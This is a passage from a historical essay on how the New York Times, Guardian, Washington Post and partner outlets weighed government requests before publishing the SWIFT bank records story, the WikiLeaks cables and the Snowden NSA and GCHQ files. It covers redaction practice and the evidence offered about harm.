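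Keller's main justification for publishing was the lack of oversight. The government had begun the programme as an emergency measure and was still running it nearly five years later without specific approval from Congress. Byron Calame, the Times's public editor, examined this in a column that Newswatch reposted as *Secrecy, security, the president and the press* (2006). Lichtblau told him that the administration had at first briefed only a few congressional leaders, and briefed the full intelligence committees only after it learned that the Times was preparing a story. If so, the newspaper's inquiries led to some oversight before it published the story.

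Calame concluded in July that the Times had been right to publish. In October he wrote that it was a close call but the article should not have run, because the programme appeared to be legal in the United States and nobody had shown that officials misused private data. He admitted that the political attacks on the paper had influenced his earlier judgment.

The reaction to the bank records story was fiercer than the reaction to the wiretapping story. Bush called the disclosure "disgraceful" on 26 June and Cheney attacked the Times by name. Senator Jim Bunning accused it of treason, and Peter King, who chaired the House homeland security committee, asked for a criminal investigation. The House of Representatives voted 227 to 183 to condemn the publication of classified information. A San Francisco radio host said she would have no problem sending Keller to the gas chamber if a court convicted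 him of treason. About 1,000 readers wrote to Calame, and 85 per cent of them were critical. Most of the criticism was aimed at the New York Times, though two rivals had published the story the same evening. Keller thought the story was a "harder sell" because it is easier to explain why you exposed something that people consider a scandal.

### Whether the SWIFT disclosure did harm

Officials predicted two kinds of harm. According to Keller, the one they stressed most in private was that international bankers would stop cooperating once the public knew. Keller found this puzzling, since the subpoenas obliged SWIFT to hand over the data and he thought bankers should have little trouble defending a lawful programme with good safeguards. During the wiretapping talks, officials had similarly told the Times that telephone companies would withdraw their help, but as far as Keller knew, the companies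 had not.

The bankers did not withdraw from the programme, but officials were right to expect trouble. In September 2006 Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian data-protection law in how it supplied the records. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an interim agreement that would have kept European data flowing to the Treasury, and it did not accept a revised one until that July. The programme survived with extra European controls. Keller was too confident in assuming that a programme legal in Washington would be easy to defend in Brussels. The disclosure let Europeans object to a search of their own records that they had not known about, and whether that counts as damage depends on whether one thinks they were entitled to object.

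The other prediction was that terrorists would stop using banks. Levey made this the main point of his public statement. He said the programme had been valuable because terrorists did not know it existed, and he called the disclosure "a grave loss". Andrew McCarthy, a former federal prosecutor, also thought the disclosure might drive plotters away from banks, according to a Times report quoted by Media Matters. Snow's letter to Keller, written a few days after Levey's statement, somewhat weakens this argument. Snow said that terrorists were already relying more on cash couriers, but that the government had continued to see them using banks. They had evidently done so despite years of official boasting about tracking their money, including a six-day tour in 2003 on which Snow's aides briefed reporters about their methods. In 2002 a public United Nations report had also mentioned SWIFT in connection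 with American monitoring, though without details.

The article could still have done harm, because a plotter who suspects that someone is watching the banks may not know which records they can see. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked Negroponte for a formal assessment of the damage, according to the Overseas Press Club of America's *Press Freedom*. Aftergood had worried about harm at the time, but he told Smolkin that autumn that he saw no evidence of any.

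## The State Department cables in 2010

In the disputes over wiretapping, secret prisons and bank records, officials and editors argued about one article at a time, and a newspaper that agreed to wait could usually keep the secret for a while. In November 2010 they had to negotiate over about 250,000 diplomatic cables, the written reports sent between the State Department and its embassies. Assange's WikiLeaks had its own copy and meant to post it. Editors still decided what their own papers printed, but they could no longer keep the material secret by holding a story.

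### The archive and who shared it

The cables came from Chelsea Manning, an American army intelligence analyst in Iraq. According to the Justice Department's *WikiLeaks Founder Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced*, Manning downloaded four nearly complete government databases between January and May 2010 and sent them to WikiLeaks. They held about 90,000 reports from the war in Afghanistan, 400,000 from Iraq, 800 assessments of Guantanamo prisoners and 250,000 cables.

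None of the cables were top secret. Slightly more than half, some 133,000, had no classification at all. Of the rest, about 15,000 were marked "secret" and over 100,000 "confidential", according to Courthouse News, an American legal news service. About 500,000 people had clearance to use the database containing them, according to the Pentagon.

*Dealing With Assange and the WikiLeaks Secrets* (Keller, 2011) describes how the newspapers got involved. In June 2010 Alan Rusbridger, editor of the Guardian in London, telephoned to offer the New York Times a share of the material. The Times and the German magazine Der Spiegel joined the Guardian for the Afghan reports, and Le Monde of France joined them for the Iraq reports that October. Assange's only condition was an embargo, a promise not to publish before the day WikiLeaks would post the documents.

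Assange had fallen out with the Times by October, when he gave the Guardian the cables and told it not to share them with the Times. He invited El País of Spain to join. But other copies were already getting out, and David Leigh, the Guardian's investigations editor, decided that this released the paper from its promise and passed the cables to the Times. Assange objected for eight hours in Rusbridger's office on 1 November, then gave way. The Wall Street Journal did not take part because it would not accept conditions before it knew what the documents contained, and the Guardian turned down a request from the Washington Post, as iMediaEthics' *New York Times Editor on WikiLeaks CableGate* records.

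The five publications agreed to start publishing on 28 November. An embargo works much like a collective hold, but everybody knows when it ends, so there is less temptation to publish first. The Times still kept a summary article ready in case somebody did.

The newspapers published very little of what they had. The Times planned to post about 100 cables. By early January 2011, the newspapers and WikiLeaks had together made public 2,700 of the 251,287 cables, about 1 per cent, according to *US cautions people named in cable leaks* (2011), a Times report in the Daily FT.

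### The Afghan war logs, July 2010

The editors already knew that their own care might not protect anyone. On 25 July the Times, the Guardian and Der Spiegel had published their first articles from the Afghan reports, which journalists called the war logs. The Times had approached the White House some days earlier. It redacted from what it published the names of Afghans who had talked to American soldiers, and details that might reveal tactics or current intelligence operations. C. J. Chivers, a reporter and former Marine, cut an aircraft's departure and arrival times in case an enemy could learn something from them about the aircraft's capabilities.

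WikiLeaks posted about 75,000 of the same reports, including the names of scores of Afghans, which the newspapers had been careful to remove. The Times had feared this and had refused to link to the site, which angered Assange. Within a week the paper reported that a member of the Taliban claimed to be studying the documents to find and punish spies.

WikiLeaks changed its practice after the criticism. It ran the Iraq reports through software that removed names so thoroughly that the documents became almost unreadable. For the cables, it mostly posted versions that the newspapers had already redacted, at least until August 2011.

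### How the Times dealt with officials

The Times described its procedure in a note to readers, reprinted in *Wiki-flood* (2010). Its journalists made their own redactions before asking officials to review the cables the paper planned to post.

On 19 November Dean Baquet, by then the Times's Washington bureau chief, warned the White House. Four days later he and two colleagues met officials from the White House, the Pentagon, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies in a windowless room at the State Department. Several people along the walls never gave their names. Scott Shane, one of the reporters, noticed "an undertone of suppressed outrage and frustration".

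After that the two sides held daily conference calls. Before each call, the bureau sent the State Department the cables it planned to use in the next few days. The department circulated them to its regional specialists, who sent their reactions to a small group of officials, and that group came to the call with a list of priorities and arguments. The Times accepted some requests and rejected others, then told the other publications what officials had asked for and what it had decided. In December Keller said that the others had followed the Times's lead in most cases, according to Nieman Lab, though Der Spiegel made its own choices about cables on the German chancellor, Angela Merkel.

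The Times also forwarded the officials' concerns to WikiLeaks at the suggestion of the State Department, which would not deal with Assange directly. On 26 November he wrote to the American ambassador in London, inviting the government to tell him privately which records or names would put people at significant risk. Harold Koh, the department's legal adviser, answered the next day that it would not negotiate, according to the letters published by Index on Censorship. A copy of his reply in emails released by the State Department (2015) also includes his demands that WikiLeaks stop publishing, return the documents and delete its records of them.

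Koh had reason to be wary of negotiating with WikiLeaks, which had exposed informants four months earlier. A list of the names most dangerous to publish would also have been valuable in itself. The department sent its concerns through the Times instead, and so got some of the protection that direct negotiation might have brought without appearing to approve of the release.

The government had asked the Times to drop the wiretapping story, but it did not ask the paper to drop the cables or seek an injunction. Either would have been pointless because four European publications and WikiLeaks had the same cables. Officials condemned WikiLeaks and disputed some of the paper's conclusions, but Keller says they also thanked the Times for handling the documents carefully.

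### Should a newspaper hand over the list?

The Guardian was less cooperative. On 26 November Rusbridger joined a conference call with Philip Crowley, the State Department's spokesman, and officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council. Crowley offered help if the Guardian would share the documents it planned to use. Hillary Clinton's private secretary then asked for the numbers of the cables, and Rusbridger refused.

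The blog emptywheel's *Unlike the Guardian, the NYT Told State Precisely What WikiLeaks Cables It* (2011) contrasted this with the Times's conduct and accused the Times of collaborating in damage control. It also suggested, without proof, that people investigating the leak might have been among the officials at these meetings. The Sterling case showed that this worry is reasonable, but the risk to the source was smaller here because Manning had been under arrest for months.

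Rusbridger's refusal also hurt the Guardian less than it might seem, because the paper still received the officials' objections through the Times and could consider them without revealing anything itself. If all five publications had refused to identify their cables, officials could not have pointed out the names that the journalists had missed.

### Three kinds of request

Keller sorted the government's requests into three groups. The first concerned people in oppressive countries who had spoken candidly to American diplomats. The Times almost always agreed to protect them, and was grateful when officials caught somebody it had overlooked. Removing a name was often not enough. Shane explained that the paper sometimes also removed references to an institution, or the date of a conversation, because a security service could compare the date with its surveillance tapes of visitors to the embassy.

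Another group of government objections concerned sensitive programmes, usually in intelligence. The paper withheld some of this material, including a cable about an intelligence-sharing arrangement that had taken years to negotiate and might collapse if exposed. In other cases the editors decided that publication would embarrass the government but do no real harm.

Finally, officials wanted to protect frank remarks by and about foreign leaders because they thought publishing them would strain relations. Keller says the editors were "mostly unconvinced". Editors can usually meet a request about an informant by cutting a few words, but the frank remarks in these cables were often the news. Some of the cables also turned out to matter for more than gossip. In a case about a German citizen whom Macedonian agents had handed to the CIA, the European Court of Human Rights noted cables in which American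 embassies reported on his case.

Officials also argued more generally that foreign governments would stop confiding in the United States, much as they had said that bankers and host countries would stop cooperating. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, thought this "overwrought", because governments deal with Washington out of need, not because they trust it to keep secrets. A few weeks after publication, a Times correspondent told Keller that these conversations were still happening. But individuals had more to fear than governments. An American diplomat in Central Asia said that an Iranian contact had refused to keep speaking to him.

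### One cable, on Iranian missiles

A request to withhold a document can damage an article even when the editors have honest reasons for agreeing, as happened with a cable from February 2010. The cable recorded talks between American and Russian officials about missiles in Iran and North Korea. On 28 November the Times used it to report that American intelligence had concluded that Iran had obtained 19 advanced BM-25 missiles from North Korea, which could reach Western European capitals from Iran. The paper did not post the cable and told readers that the Obama administration had asked it not to.

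WikiLeaks did post the cable. Columbia Journalism Review's *Times Missile Story Missing a Half* (2010) compared it with the Times story and found that the Times had left out the Russian side of the meeting. The Russians had called the BM-25 a "mysterious missile". They said that nobody had seen North Korea test it and that they could not see why Iran would buy an untested weapon. They asked whether the Americans had a photograph of one in Iran, and the Americans did not. The Washington Post then quoted a senior American intelligence official who thought Iran had probably received kits of parts and not whole missiles.

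Neither side in the talks was neutral. The Americans wanted support for a missile shield that the Russians opposed, and the Russians were embarrassed that their technology had turned up in both countries' missiles. So the Times could reasonably have reported the American view as more credible, as long as it told readers that the Russians disagreed. It later went back to the cables and to experts and reported that the evidence presented "a murkier picture".

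There is no evidence that officials asked the Times to omit the Russians' doubts, and the reporters seem to have made that choice themselves. But because the paper had agreed to withhold the cable's text, its readers could not have discovered the omission from the Times alone. Outsiders do not know what in the cable worried officials, so they can't tell whether the paper could have posted a redacted version instead. An editor who agrees to withhold a document should at least check that the article represents it fairly, because readers can't.

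### Redacting hundreds of documents

Columbia University's case study *Redactions and reporting* describes the work needed to publish even a small selection of the cables. More than 25 reporters and editors worked on them at the Guardian before publication. Reporters redacted the cables behind their own stories. Jon Casson, the production manager, then read every cable in full, even when a story used only two paragraphs, because the newspapers had promised to post whole cables. He also compared the Guardian's redactions with those of the other publications.

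Casson sometimes had to remove places and dates as well as names. When a reader might identify a source because she was a woman, he deleted "she" and "her". He also deleted "he" and "his" in other cables, so that a missing pronoun would not reveal that a source was a woman. Someone at WikiLeaks noticed that a security service could match the length of a blacked-out passage to a name, so WikiLeaks advised everyone to replace each redacted passage with a dozen capital Xs.

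Casson and two helpers at first processed more than 200 cables a day, and his spreadsheet eventually tracked more than 900. At 200 a day, processing the whole archive would have taken almost three and a half years. The partners sometimes published different versions of the same cable, so a reader who compared them could have recovered what one paper had removed.

The publications also disagreed about whether to cover some subjects. Some cables revealed that Yemen's government had promised to claim American air strikes on militants as its own. The Times was reluctant to publicise some of this material for fear of damaging an important relationship, and Der Spiegel agreed. The Guardian and El País saw no real danger, and Le Monde could not decide. Rusbridger recalled one side warning that the papers would have blood on their hands, and the other answering that newspapers had previously suppressed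 stories over Iraq to help people who seemed to be on their side. The partners eventually agreed on which stories to run. The Washington Post's old rule, almost never to withhold a fact that exposed a government lie, would have favoured publishing the Yemen cables.

### The unredacted release in 2011

The newspapers' redactions held for nine months, until people could use a published password to read the full cables. Supporters had copied collections of WikiLeaks material to several websites as a precaution against censorship, and these included an encrypted file of all the cables. In early 2011 Leigh published a book about WikiLeaks that included the password. Anyone who realised that it opened that file could read everything, and WikiLeaks could not change the password on copies it did not control.

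In *WikiLeaks reveals all, media groups criticize move*, Satter (2011) reported for the Associated Press that WikiLeaks accused the Guardian of exposing the password. Guardian journalists replied that WikiLeaks had put the file online by accident and that Assange had never bothered to change the password. The leak required both the exposed password and the online file. In *Leak at WikiLeaks*, written for Der Spiegel, Stöcker (2011) attributed the leak to a series of blunders by WikiLeaks and its supporters.

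On 26 August Assange told a State Department lawyer by phone that the whole set might become public within days. Assange Defense's *Assange's Call to the State Department*, a transcript published by his supporters, shows he blamed a former colleague, Daniel Domscheit-Berg, for telling people how to find and open the file. He asked the department to warn any sources it had not yet reached. He also said WikiLeaks had just released about 100,000 unclassified cables to reduce the demand for the rest.

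That release made the problem worse. WikiLeaks had left sources' names in some of the new cables, according to *Wikileaks leaves names of diplomatic sources in cables* (2011), a New York Times report in The Tech. Steven Aftergood, a critic of government secrecy, told the Los Angeles Times that WikiLeaks seemed to have abandoned redaction once it went from publishing a few dozen cables a day to tens of thousands (*WikiLeaks publishes cables exposing confidential sources*, 2011).

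Uncensored copies were circulating on the internet by 1 September. The next day WikiLeaks posted all 251,287 cables on its own site and suggested on Twitter that it had no choice. The five publications said in a joint statement, reprinted in Opinio Juris' *Former Media Partners Condemn Wikileaks* (2011), that they could not defend "the needless publication of the complete data". By then any capable intelligence service could probably have obtained the file, but posting it openly also made it easy to use for local police officers or hostile employers who would never have found and decrypted a hidden copy.

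### What officials could show about harm

The newspapers' restraint gave the State Department time to warn people. By January 2011 it had a team of 30 in Washington contacting hundreds of activists, officials and businesspeople named in the cables, and it had moved a handful to safer places. Its main concern was the 99 per cent of the archive still unpublished. Officials knew of nobody who had been attacked or imprisoned as a direct result of the published cables, but they cautioned that many dissidents already faced constant harassment, which made it hard to establish whether the cables were to blame.

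The Afghans named in the war logs had no such warning before publication. The military notified people afterwards, in some cases whole villages, and did not get its final report on the work until May 2011, according to testimony reported by Courthouse News. Robert Carr, the retired general who had led the Pentagon's review, testified at Manning's sentencing hearing in July 2013. Courthouse News' *Military Fails to Link Leaks With Any Deaths* reports that he had never heard of anyone named in the Afghan logs being killed. The Taliban had claimed to have executed an informant named in the logs, but the man's name was not in them. Carr also said that the military could not find some of the people named, so his testimony does not rule out deaths it did not know about.

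Officials said more about the harm done by the cables, but gave few details in public. Michael Kozak, who led the State Department group responsible for people at risk, testified that the group was still helping some of those it had relocated to get legal status where they now lived. He said some democracy activists could no longer work and others were afraid to talk to American diplomats, but the numbers were classified. Brady Kiesling, a retired diplomat, doubted that there were many such cases, because repressive governments usually already knew who the activists were, and the cables tended to show that the activists were what they claimed to be.

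MPR News' *Witness* (2013) reports that Patrick Kennedy, another department official, conceded that the department had never completed a damage assessment. He still insisted that the harm was real, because officials cannot know what people have stopped telling them. Crowley, who had left the department by then, thought the cables had done no lasting strategic damage. But in MPR News' *State Dept. 'horrified' by WikiLeaks releases* (2013), he told the Associated Press that it was false to say there had been no harm, because people's lives and careers had been put at risk.

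The American government made its fullest public claim of harm when it tried to extradite Assange from Britain. According to the High Court of Justice's *Julian Paul Assange v Government of the United States of America* (2024), it said that hundreds of people had been at risk, that some had moved, and that their own countries had arrested or investigated others. Some had disappeared, but it could not prove that WikiLeaks was the cause. American forces had also found letters showing that Osama bin Laden had obtained the Afghan reports and the cables. When Assange pleaded guilty in June 2024, the judge noted that the government had identified "no personal victim", according to The Star's *US calls Julian Assange actions dangerous even as judge notes no victims* (2024). She took this to mean that the disclosures had caused no known physical injury. Nobody has proved a death, and the best-supported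 harm, still a serious one, is that people had to leave home or give up their work.

American prosecutors limited the charges about publication to documents that named human sources, and the Justice Department contrasted WikiLeaks with the news organisations that had removed such names. The law did not require prosecutors to make this distinction. The parts of the Espionage Act they used punish the disclosure of defence information to people not entitled to it, and make no exception for a newspaper that redacts carefully.

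## The Snowden documents, 2013 to 2014

In the summer of 2013 Edward Snowden gave several journalists tens of thousands of files he had copied from the internal servers of the NSA and its British partner, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Most were top secret, a higher classification than any of the State Department cables had. Snowden was 29, worked for the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and had earlier been a technical assistant at the CIA, as Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras reported in *Edward Snowden* (2013). He avoided the New York Times because it had delayed publishing the wiretapping story for a year.

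Snowden went to Glenn Greenwald, a Guardian columnist who lived in Rio de Janeiro, to the film-maker Laura Poitras in Berlin, and to Barton Gellman, who took the story to the Washington Post. Gellman had negotiated with the White House in 2002 over a story about government bunkers. In June 2013 Snowden met Greenwald, Poitras and Ewen MacAskill, a Guardian reporter, in a Hong Kong hotel.

Snowden left publication to the journalists, whereas Assange had kept his own copy of the cables and published from it. Greenwald explained in The Intercept (2014) that Snowden had asked the journalists to make careful judgements about what to print, and had played no part in those decisions since leaving Hong Kong. Several newsrooms therefore held overlapping sets of files and negotiated with officials separately, so an official who persuaded one editor to leave something out still had to persuade the others.

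### Four hours for the Verizon order

The Guardian published first. By 5 June it had a secret court order requiring Verizon, one of the largest American telephone companies, to give the NSA the records of all its customers' calls. The Times had left this kind of bulk collection out of its 2005 wiretapping article.

Janine Gibson, who edited the Guardian's American edition in New York, took legal advice and then gave the NSA four hours to comment. Guardian journalist Luke Harding described what followed in *The Snowden Files*, extracted in Gulf News as *My primary fear is that they will come after my family*. He thought four hours was fair by British standards, since officials could make a few calls and agree on a response, but he knew that Washington would find it outrageous. By comparison, the Treasury had talked to the Times for two months about bank records.

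The White House set up a conference call with Sean Joyce, deputy director of the FBI; Chris Inglis, deputy director of the NSA; and Robert Litt, the top lawyer in the office of the director of national intelligence. Alan Rusbridger, the Guardian's editor-in-chief, was on a plane to New York, so Gibson told the officials that the final decision was hers. After 20 minutes the two sides were repeating themselves. One official lost his temper and shouted that no serious news organisation would publish the story. Gibson replied that the paper would decide for itself, and the story went online just after 7 p.m.

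Harding tells this from the Guardian's side, and the officials may remember the call differently. In his account, nobody on the call identified a fact that the paper could cut. Such a fact would have been hard to find, because the order was a short legal document that named no agents, and the secret was that the government was collecting everybody's records. Officials could ask only for the whole story to be withheld, as they had in 2004.

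Gibson also had reasons to hurry. Snowden had checked into the hotel under his own name, and the reporters feared that the authorities would find him at any moment. Greenwald was ready to publish the story himself or take it to another outlet if the Guardian hesitated. Four hours is too short for an agency to assess damage properly, but it was long enough for officials to warn that a particular person would be in danger, and none did. A longer wait would probably have protected little. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case in which the telephone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

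### PRISM and the nine company names

The Washington Post published its first story the next day. It described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA collected e-mails, files and other data from nine American internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple.

Gellman had been working on the story for longer. Snowden had asked the Post to guarantee that it would publish the full text of a 41-slide NSA presentation on PRISM within 72 hours. Gellman answered that the paper would not guarantee what it published or when, according to his account quoted in Mother Jones (2013). The Post ran the story two weeks later, after asking officials what harm it might do. It printed four of the 41 slides.

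In those talks officials most wanted the Post to remove the names of the nine companies. Gellman described the exchange at a conference that October, which Peterson (2013) covered in *Post reporter*. The government argued, roughly, that the companies would stop cooperating if the Post exposed them. Gellman replied, "that's why we are including them." He said he was not trying to end the cooperation, but if the harm was customers disliking what a company or the government was doing, that was the accountability newspapers are supposed to promote. He accepted that some other things in the slides raised legitimate security concerns.

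Officials had also predicted a loss of cooperation from telephone companies in 2005 and from bankers in 2006. The Post had given some weight to cooperation when it left out the names of the countries that hosted CIA prisons, but in that case Leonard Downie was considering whether those countries might stop helping in other ways. With PRISM, the cooperation at risk was the subject of the story. The people with most reason to object to PRISM were the companies' customers, many of whom read the Post, and they could not have objected to a company the paper had not named.

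The companies could not withdraw, because the law obliged them to hand over the data. But after the Post named them, they argued in public and in lawsuits for permission to say more about the programme. Gellman thought they had previously had little reason to fight for disclosure, since the information the NSA collected was not theirs and the market put no pressure on them. Officials were right that the names would hurt the companies. Peterson cites a forecast that the NSA disclosures as a whole, which covered far more than PRISM, could cost $35 billion over three years.

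The Post was much more cautious with the slides than with the names. Reason reported that only five slides were public at that point, and that Gellman had written that anyone who saw them all would not publish them. The Hindu's *Washington Post releases four new Prism slides* (2013) reported that the Post released four more at the end of June, with some redactions.

This caution made one part of the story harder to check. The NSA's slides described collection directly from the companies' servers, but Apple and Facebook denied giving any government agency direct access. The Washington Post suggested that the slides might be imprecise, because another classified report described staff sending instructions to equipment at the companies' sites. Readers could not judge this from four slides, but the Post's notes on the later ones explained that the FBI placed government equipment on company property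 to retrieve the data. The Times had faced a similar problem with the Iranian missile cable, but the Post went back and published more.

### The Cabinet Secretary's visits

On 16 June, by Rusbridger's recollection, the Guardian published its first story specifically about GCHQ, which had spied on foreign leaders at two G20 summits. The paper did not consult the British authorities beforehand. Rusbridger later said this was because he feared prior restraint, which British courts can impose far more easily than American ones.

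Gulf News' *Edward Snowden*, the next part of Harding's extract, describes the government's response. The day after the G20 story, Craig Oliver, press officer to Prime Minister David Cameron, telephoned Rusbridger and said that some officials wanted to jail him but were not going to do it. Sir Jeremy Heywood, the Cabinet Secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, then came to the Guardian's offices. In a column quoted by Columbia Journalism Review's *Guardian bombshells in an escalating battle against journalism* (2013), Rusbridger wrote that in two meetings a very senior official demanded that the paper return or destroy everything it was working on. Poynter quotes a harsher remark that Harding attributes to Heywood: "A lot of people in government think you should be closed down."

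Heywood told Rusbridger that foreign powers would target the Guardian, and asked whether he knew how many Chinese agents were on his staff. This argument was about where the files were kept, and would have applied even if the paper had published nothing more from them. The government repeated it later in a court filing, saying it had "no confidence in their ability to keep the material safe".

Rusbridger answered that other copies existed in New York, Berlin and Rio, and he made sure that one stayed in the United States. The Guardian sent a small, heavily encrypted selection by courier to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and shared its files with Jill Abramson, by then executive editor of the New York Times. The First Amendment, which had defeated the injunction over the Pentagon Papers, protected the files there. Pressure from the British government thus led the Guardian to give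 a large set of Snowden's documents to the New York Times, which he had avoided.

Heywood and Oliver came back on 12 July and asked for the files. Heywood said he believed the Guardian had 30 to 40 documents, but it had about 58,000. "We can do this nicely, or we can go to law," he said. Rusbridger suggested that GCHQ send experts to advise the paper on security, and expected the next meeting to be about that. A few days later Oliver told him, "You've had your fun. Now it's time to hand the files back."

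Oliver Robbins, Cameron's deputy national security adviser, phoned the next morning. Rusbridger asked whether the government would close the paper down if it did not comply, and Robbins said yes. Harding writes that it was never clear whether Robbins meant an injunction or a visit from the police. But Rusbridger's column, quoted in Reason's *U.K. Intelligence Destroyed Newspaper's Hard Drives, Says The Guardian's Editor*, says an official confirmed that the government would go to court to force the paper to surrender the material unless it handed over or destroyed the files.

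### The destruction of the computers, July 2013

Robbins then told Paul Johnson, the Guardian's deputy editor, that the government wanted to seize the paper's computers. Johnson refused, citing a duty to Snowden and to the Guardian's journalists. He offered to have staff destroy the machines while GCHQ watched, and Robbins agreed.

On Saturday 20 July three senior Guardian employees went down to a windowless basement with two GCHQ technicians, who gave their names as Ian and Chris. The technicians told them which parts to break. The staff took turns with angle grinders and drills, and the GCHQ men photographed the results on their phones. The staff then put the pieces into a degausser, which wipes data by destroying magnetic fields. GCHQ had brought the degausser because it cost £30,000. The work took three hours.

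Everyone in the basement knew that the reporting would continue from New York. Keith Vaz, who chaired a committee of MPs that later questioned Rusbridger, suggested that the destruction had been a public relations exercise. Rusbridger declined to call it that, and said the government had faced a hard choice between security and a free press. But he thought that if the government wanted to stop publication or keep talking to the paper, it had defeated its own purpose, because officials "lost control of the documents the moment they destroyed them in London". The destruction did remove the copy that officials considered least secure, though nobody has shown that anyone had tried to steal it.

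Critics asked why the paper had not returned the files. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why did the Guardian destroy its Snowden files?* (2013), a post on an American legal blog, pointed out that the Guardian's reporters abroad would have kept their copies whether the paper destroyed the files or returned them. Returning them would not have exposed Snowden, who had already named himself, but the British government would have learned exactly what he had taken and could have started to limit the damage. In a video interview, Rusbridger said he refused because he did not think he had Snowden's consent and because he "didn't want to help the UK authorities know what he had given us".

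The critic's argument is strongest on this second reason, because Heywood's guess of 30 to 40 documents suggests that the government badly needed the information. In 2010 the State Department could warn people named in the cables because it knew what had been taken. But a newspaper that returns a source's files when threatened gives officials a reason to threaten it again and future sources a reason to go elsewhere. The Guardian might have kept the files and offered the government a list of the names in them. Rusbridger told MPs that nobody from the government had ever asked about the names, although officials had known since June that the files contained some.

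The Guardian had already avoided consulting officials on the G20 story because it feared prior restraint. The Bush administration had similarly lost its advance notice of the wiretapping story in 2005 because of talk of an injunction. According to Rusbridger's summary, Robbins later said in a witness statement that the government had not sought an injunction because the Guardian was behaving responsibly.

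### The encryption stories, September 2013

On 5 September the Guardian, the Times and ProPublica reported together that the NSA and GCHQ could defeat much of the encryption that protects bank transactions, medical records, e-mails and internet chats. The agencies' methods included supercomputers and court orders, according to *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, the article the Times and ProPublica shared. The agencies had also secretly inserted weaknesses, known as backdoors, into products that people believed were secure.

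Intelligence officials asked the Times, ProPublica and the Guardian not to publish, saying that foreign targets might switch to forms of encryption or communication that would be harder to collect or read. The organisations removed some specific facts and published the rest, because they thought the public should debate government actions that weakened the public's protection. The Times told its readers about this in a paragraph that Techdirt's *Feds Beg NY Times, Pro Publica Not To Reveal That They've Inserted* (2013) reproduces. The Guardian's version also disclosed the request and the omissions, as Poynter's *NYT/Guardian/ProPublica collaboration* noted. Poynter wondered whether all three had removed the same facts, and none of them said which facts they had removed. Abramson later called the decision to publish "not a particularly anguished one".

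In *Why We Published the Decryption Story*, ProPublica conceded that some criminals and would-be terrorists might change their behaviour because of the article, a risk editors often play down. It distinguished the story from the Chicago Tribune's 1942 report on the Japanese naval code, which it considered a mistake, because the wartime codebreakers had read only military messages, while the NSA's methods reached everyone's. It also argued that if the government had secretly learned to read minds, the ability would be an enormously valuable weapon against terrorism, but people would still need to know it existed so that they could discuss it and agree on safeguards.

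The analogy is a good answer to the claim that the whole programme must stay secret, but it doesn't settle how much detail to publish, which was the government's main complaint afterwards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied the next day that everyone knew the NSA broke codes, since this was on its website, but that the stories gave adversaries a "road map" to its specific techniques. Outsiders can't judge this claim without knowing what the editors had already removed. But if officials cared mainly about specific techniques, they would have done better to give the editors a list of techniques to leave out than to ask them to drop the article.

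A passage that the Times blacked out in the NSA's secret budget request for 2013 turned out to be less important than people thought. Security experts suspected that it contained the names of encryption standards the agency had broken, and they wanted the names so that people could stop using the affected products. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) explains that editors held the passage back because no document in the archive listed most of the compromised standards, so naming one or two might have persuaded people that the rest were safe. Some editors also worried about telling terrorists which standards to avoid.

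In December 2015 researchers found a backdoor in equipment made by the network company Juniper, which revived the argument. The Intercept re-examined the passage and printed the missing words in January 2016. They referred to "the two leading encryption chips" without naming them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, would not guess which companies made the chips. He said he had heard that many foreign buyers were now suspicious of all American encryption products, although he thought the NSA had probably compromised only a minority. The redaction may have added to that suspicion, because experts had imagined that it hid a list of names. Even without names, the passage could have led a careful adversary to stop using the two leading chips.

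### Rusbridger's evidence to Parliament

On 3 December 2013 Rusbridger told the Home Affairs Committee that the Guardian had consulted the relevant authorities on all but one of its roughly 35 Snowden stories, and had been in touch with officials more than 100 times. The contacts included the White House, the Pentagon, the FBI and the NSA in the United States, and Downing Street, the Cabinet Office and GCHQ in Britain. The transcript is in the House of Commons report *Counter-terrorism*.

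Rusbridger also said that the Guardian had made public about 1 per cent of the 58,000 files it held, a figure the BBC used in its headline, *Only 1% of Snowden files published*. Later in the session he said it had published 26 documents. The two figures don't match, since 1 per cent of 58,000 is 580. The larger figure may include files that reporters drew on without printing them. Either way, the Guardian published far less of what it had than WikiLeaks did, and published it slowly, at a rate Rusbridger described as "a trickle".

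Consultation had improved since the G20 story. Rusbridger had at first avoided the committee that runs Britain's advisory notices, which wrote to editors that June, partly because he did not realise that its secretary would not share his material with the rest of the government. He had since come to an understanding with the secretary, Air Vice-Marshal Andrew Vallance, who had visited the paper to talk to its reporters. By Rusbridger's account, Vallance usually replied that a story might be politically embarrassing but would not endanger national security, and said that nothing he had seen put lives at risk.

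MPs were more worried about the names of intelligence staff in the files. Rusbridger said the Guardian had never printed one, but he acknowledged it had sent documents to the New York Times with the names still in them. When Mark Reckless asked why nobody had removed them first, he answered that there were 58,000 documents. The Times had agreed not to use the names. Michael Ellis suggested that sending them abroad was a crime under the Terrorism Act, and Reckless said Rusbridger had just admitted to a crime. British prosecutors never charged Rusbridger. He had told Heywood about the transfer at the time and given him Abramson's contact details, so the government could have raised the names with her directly.

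The committee agreed its report in April 2014. It concluded that the system for overseeing the intelligence agencies was not effective, which was close to what Rusbridger had argued. David Winnick, a Labour member, then proposed a sentence congratulating media outlets, including the Guardian, that had reported responsibly on the Snowden material. The committee rejected it by four votes to three.

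### Redactions that failed

Besides searching the documents for names and technical details, newspapers had to remove those details from the files they posted. In January 2014 the New York Times posted an NSA presentation as a PDF with three passages blacked out, but whoever prepared it had covered the text with black shapes without deleting it. According to Techdirt's *New York Times Suffers Redaction Failure, Exposes Name Of NSA Agent* (2014), readers could read the blacked-out text by copying it and pasting it elsewhere. Cryptome, a website that publishes secret documents, seems to have noticed the error first.

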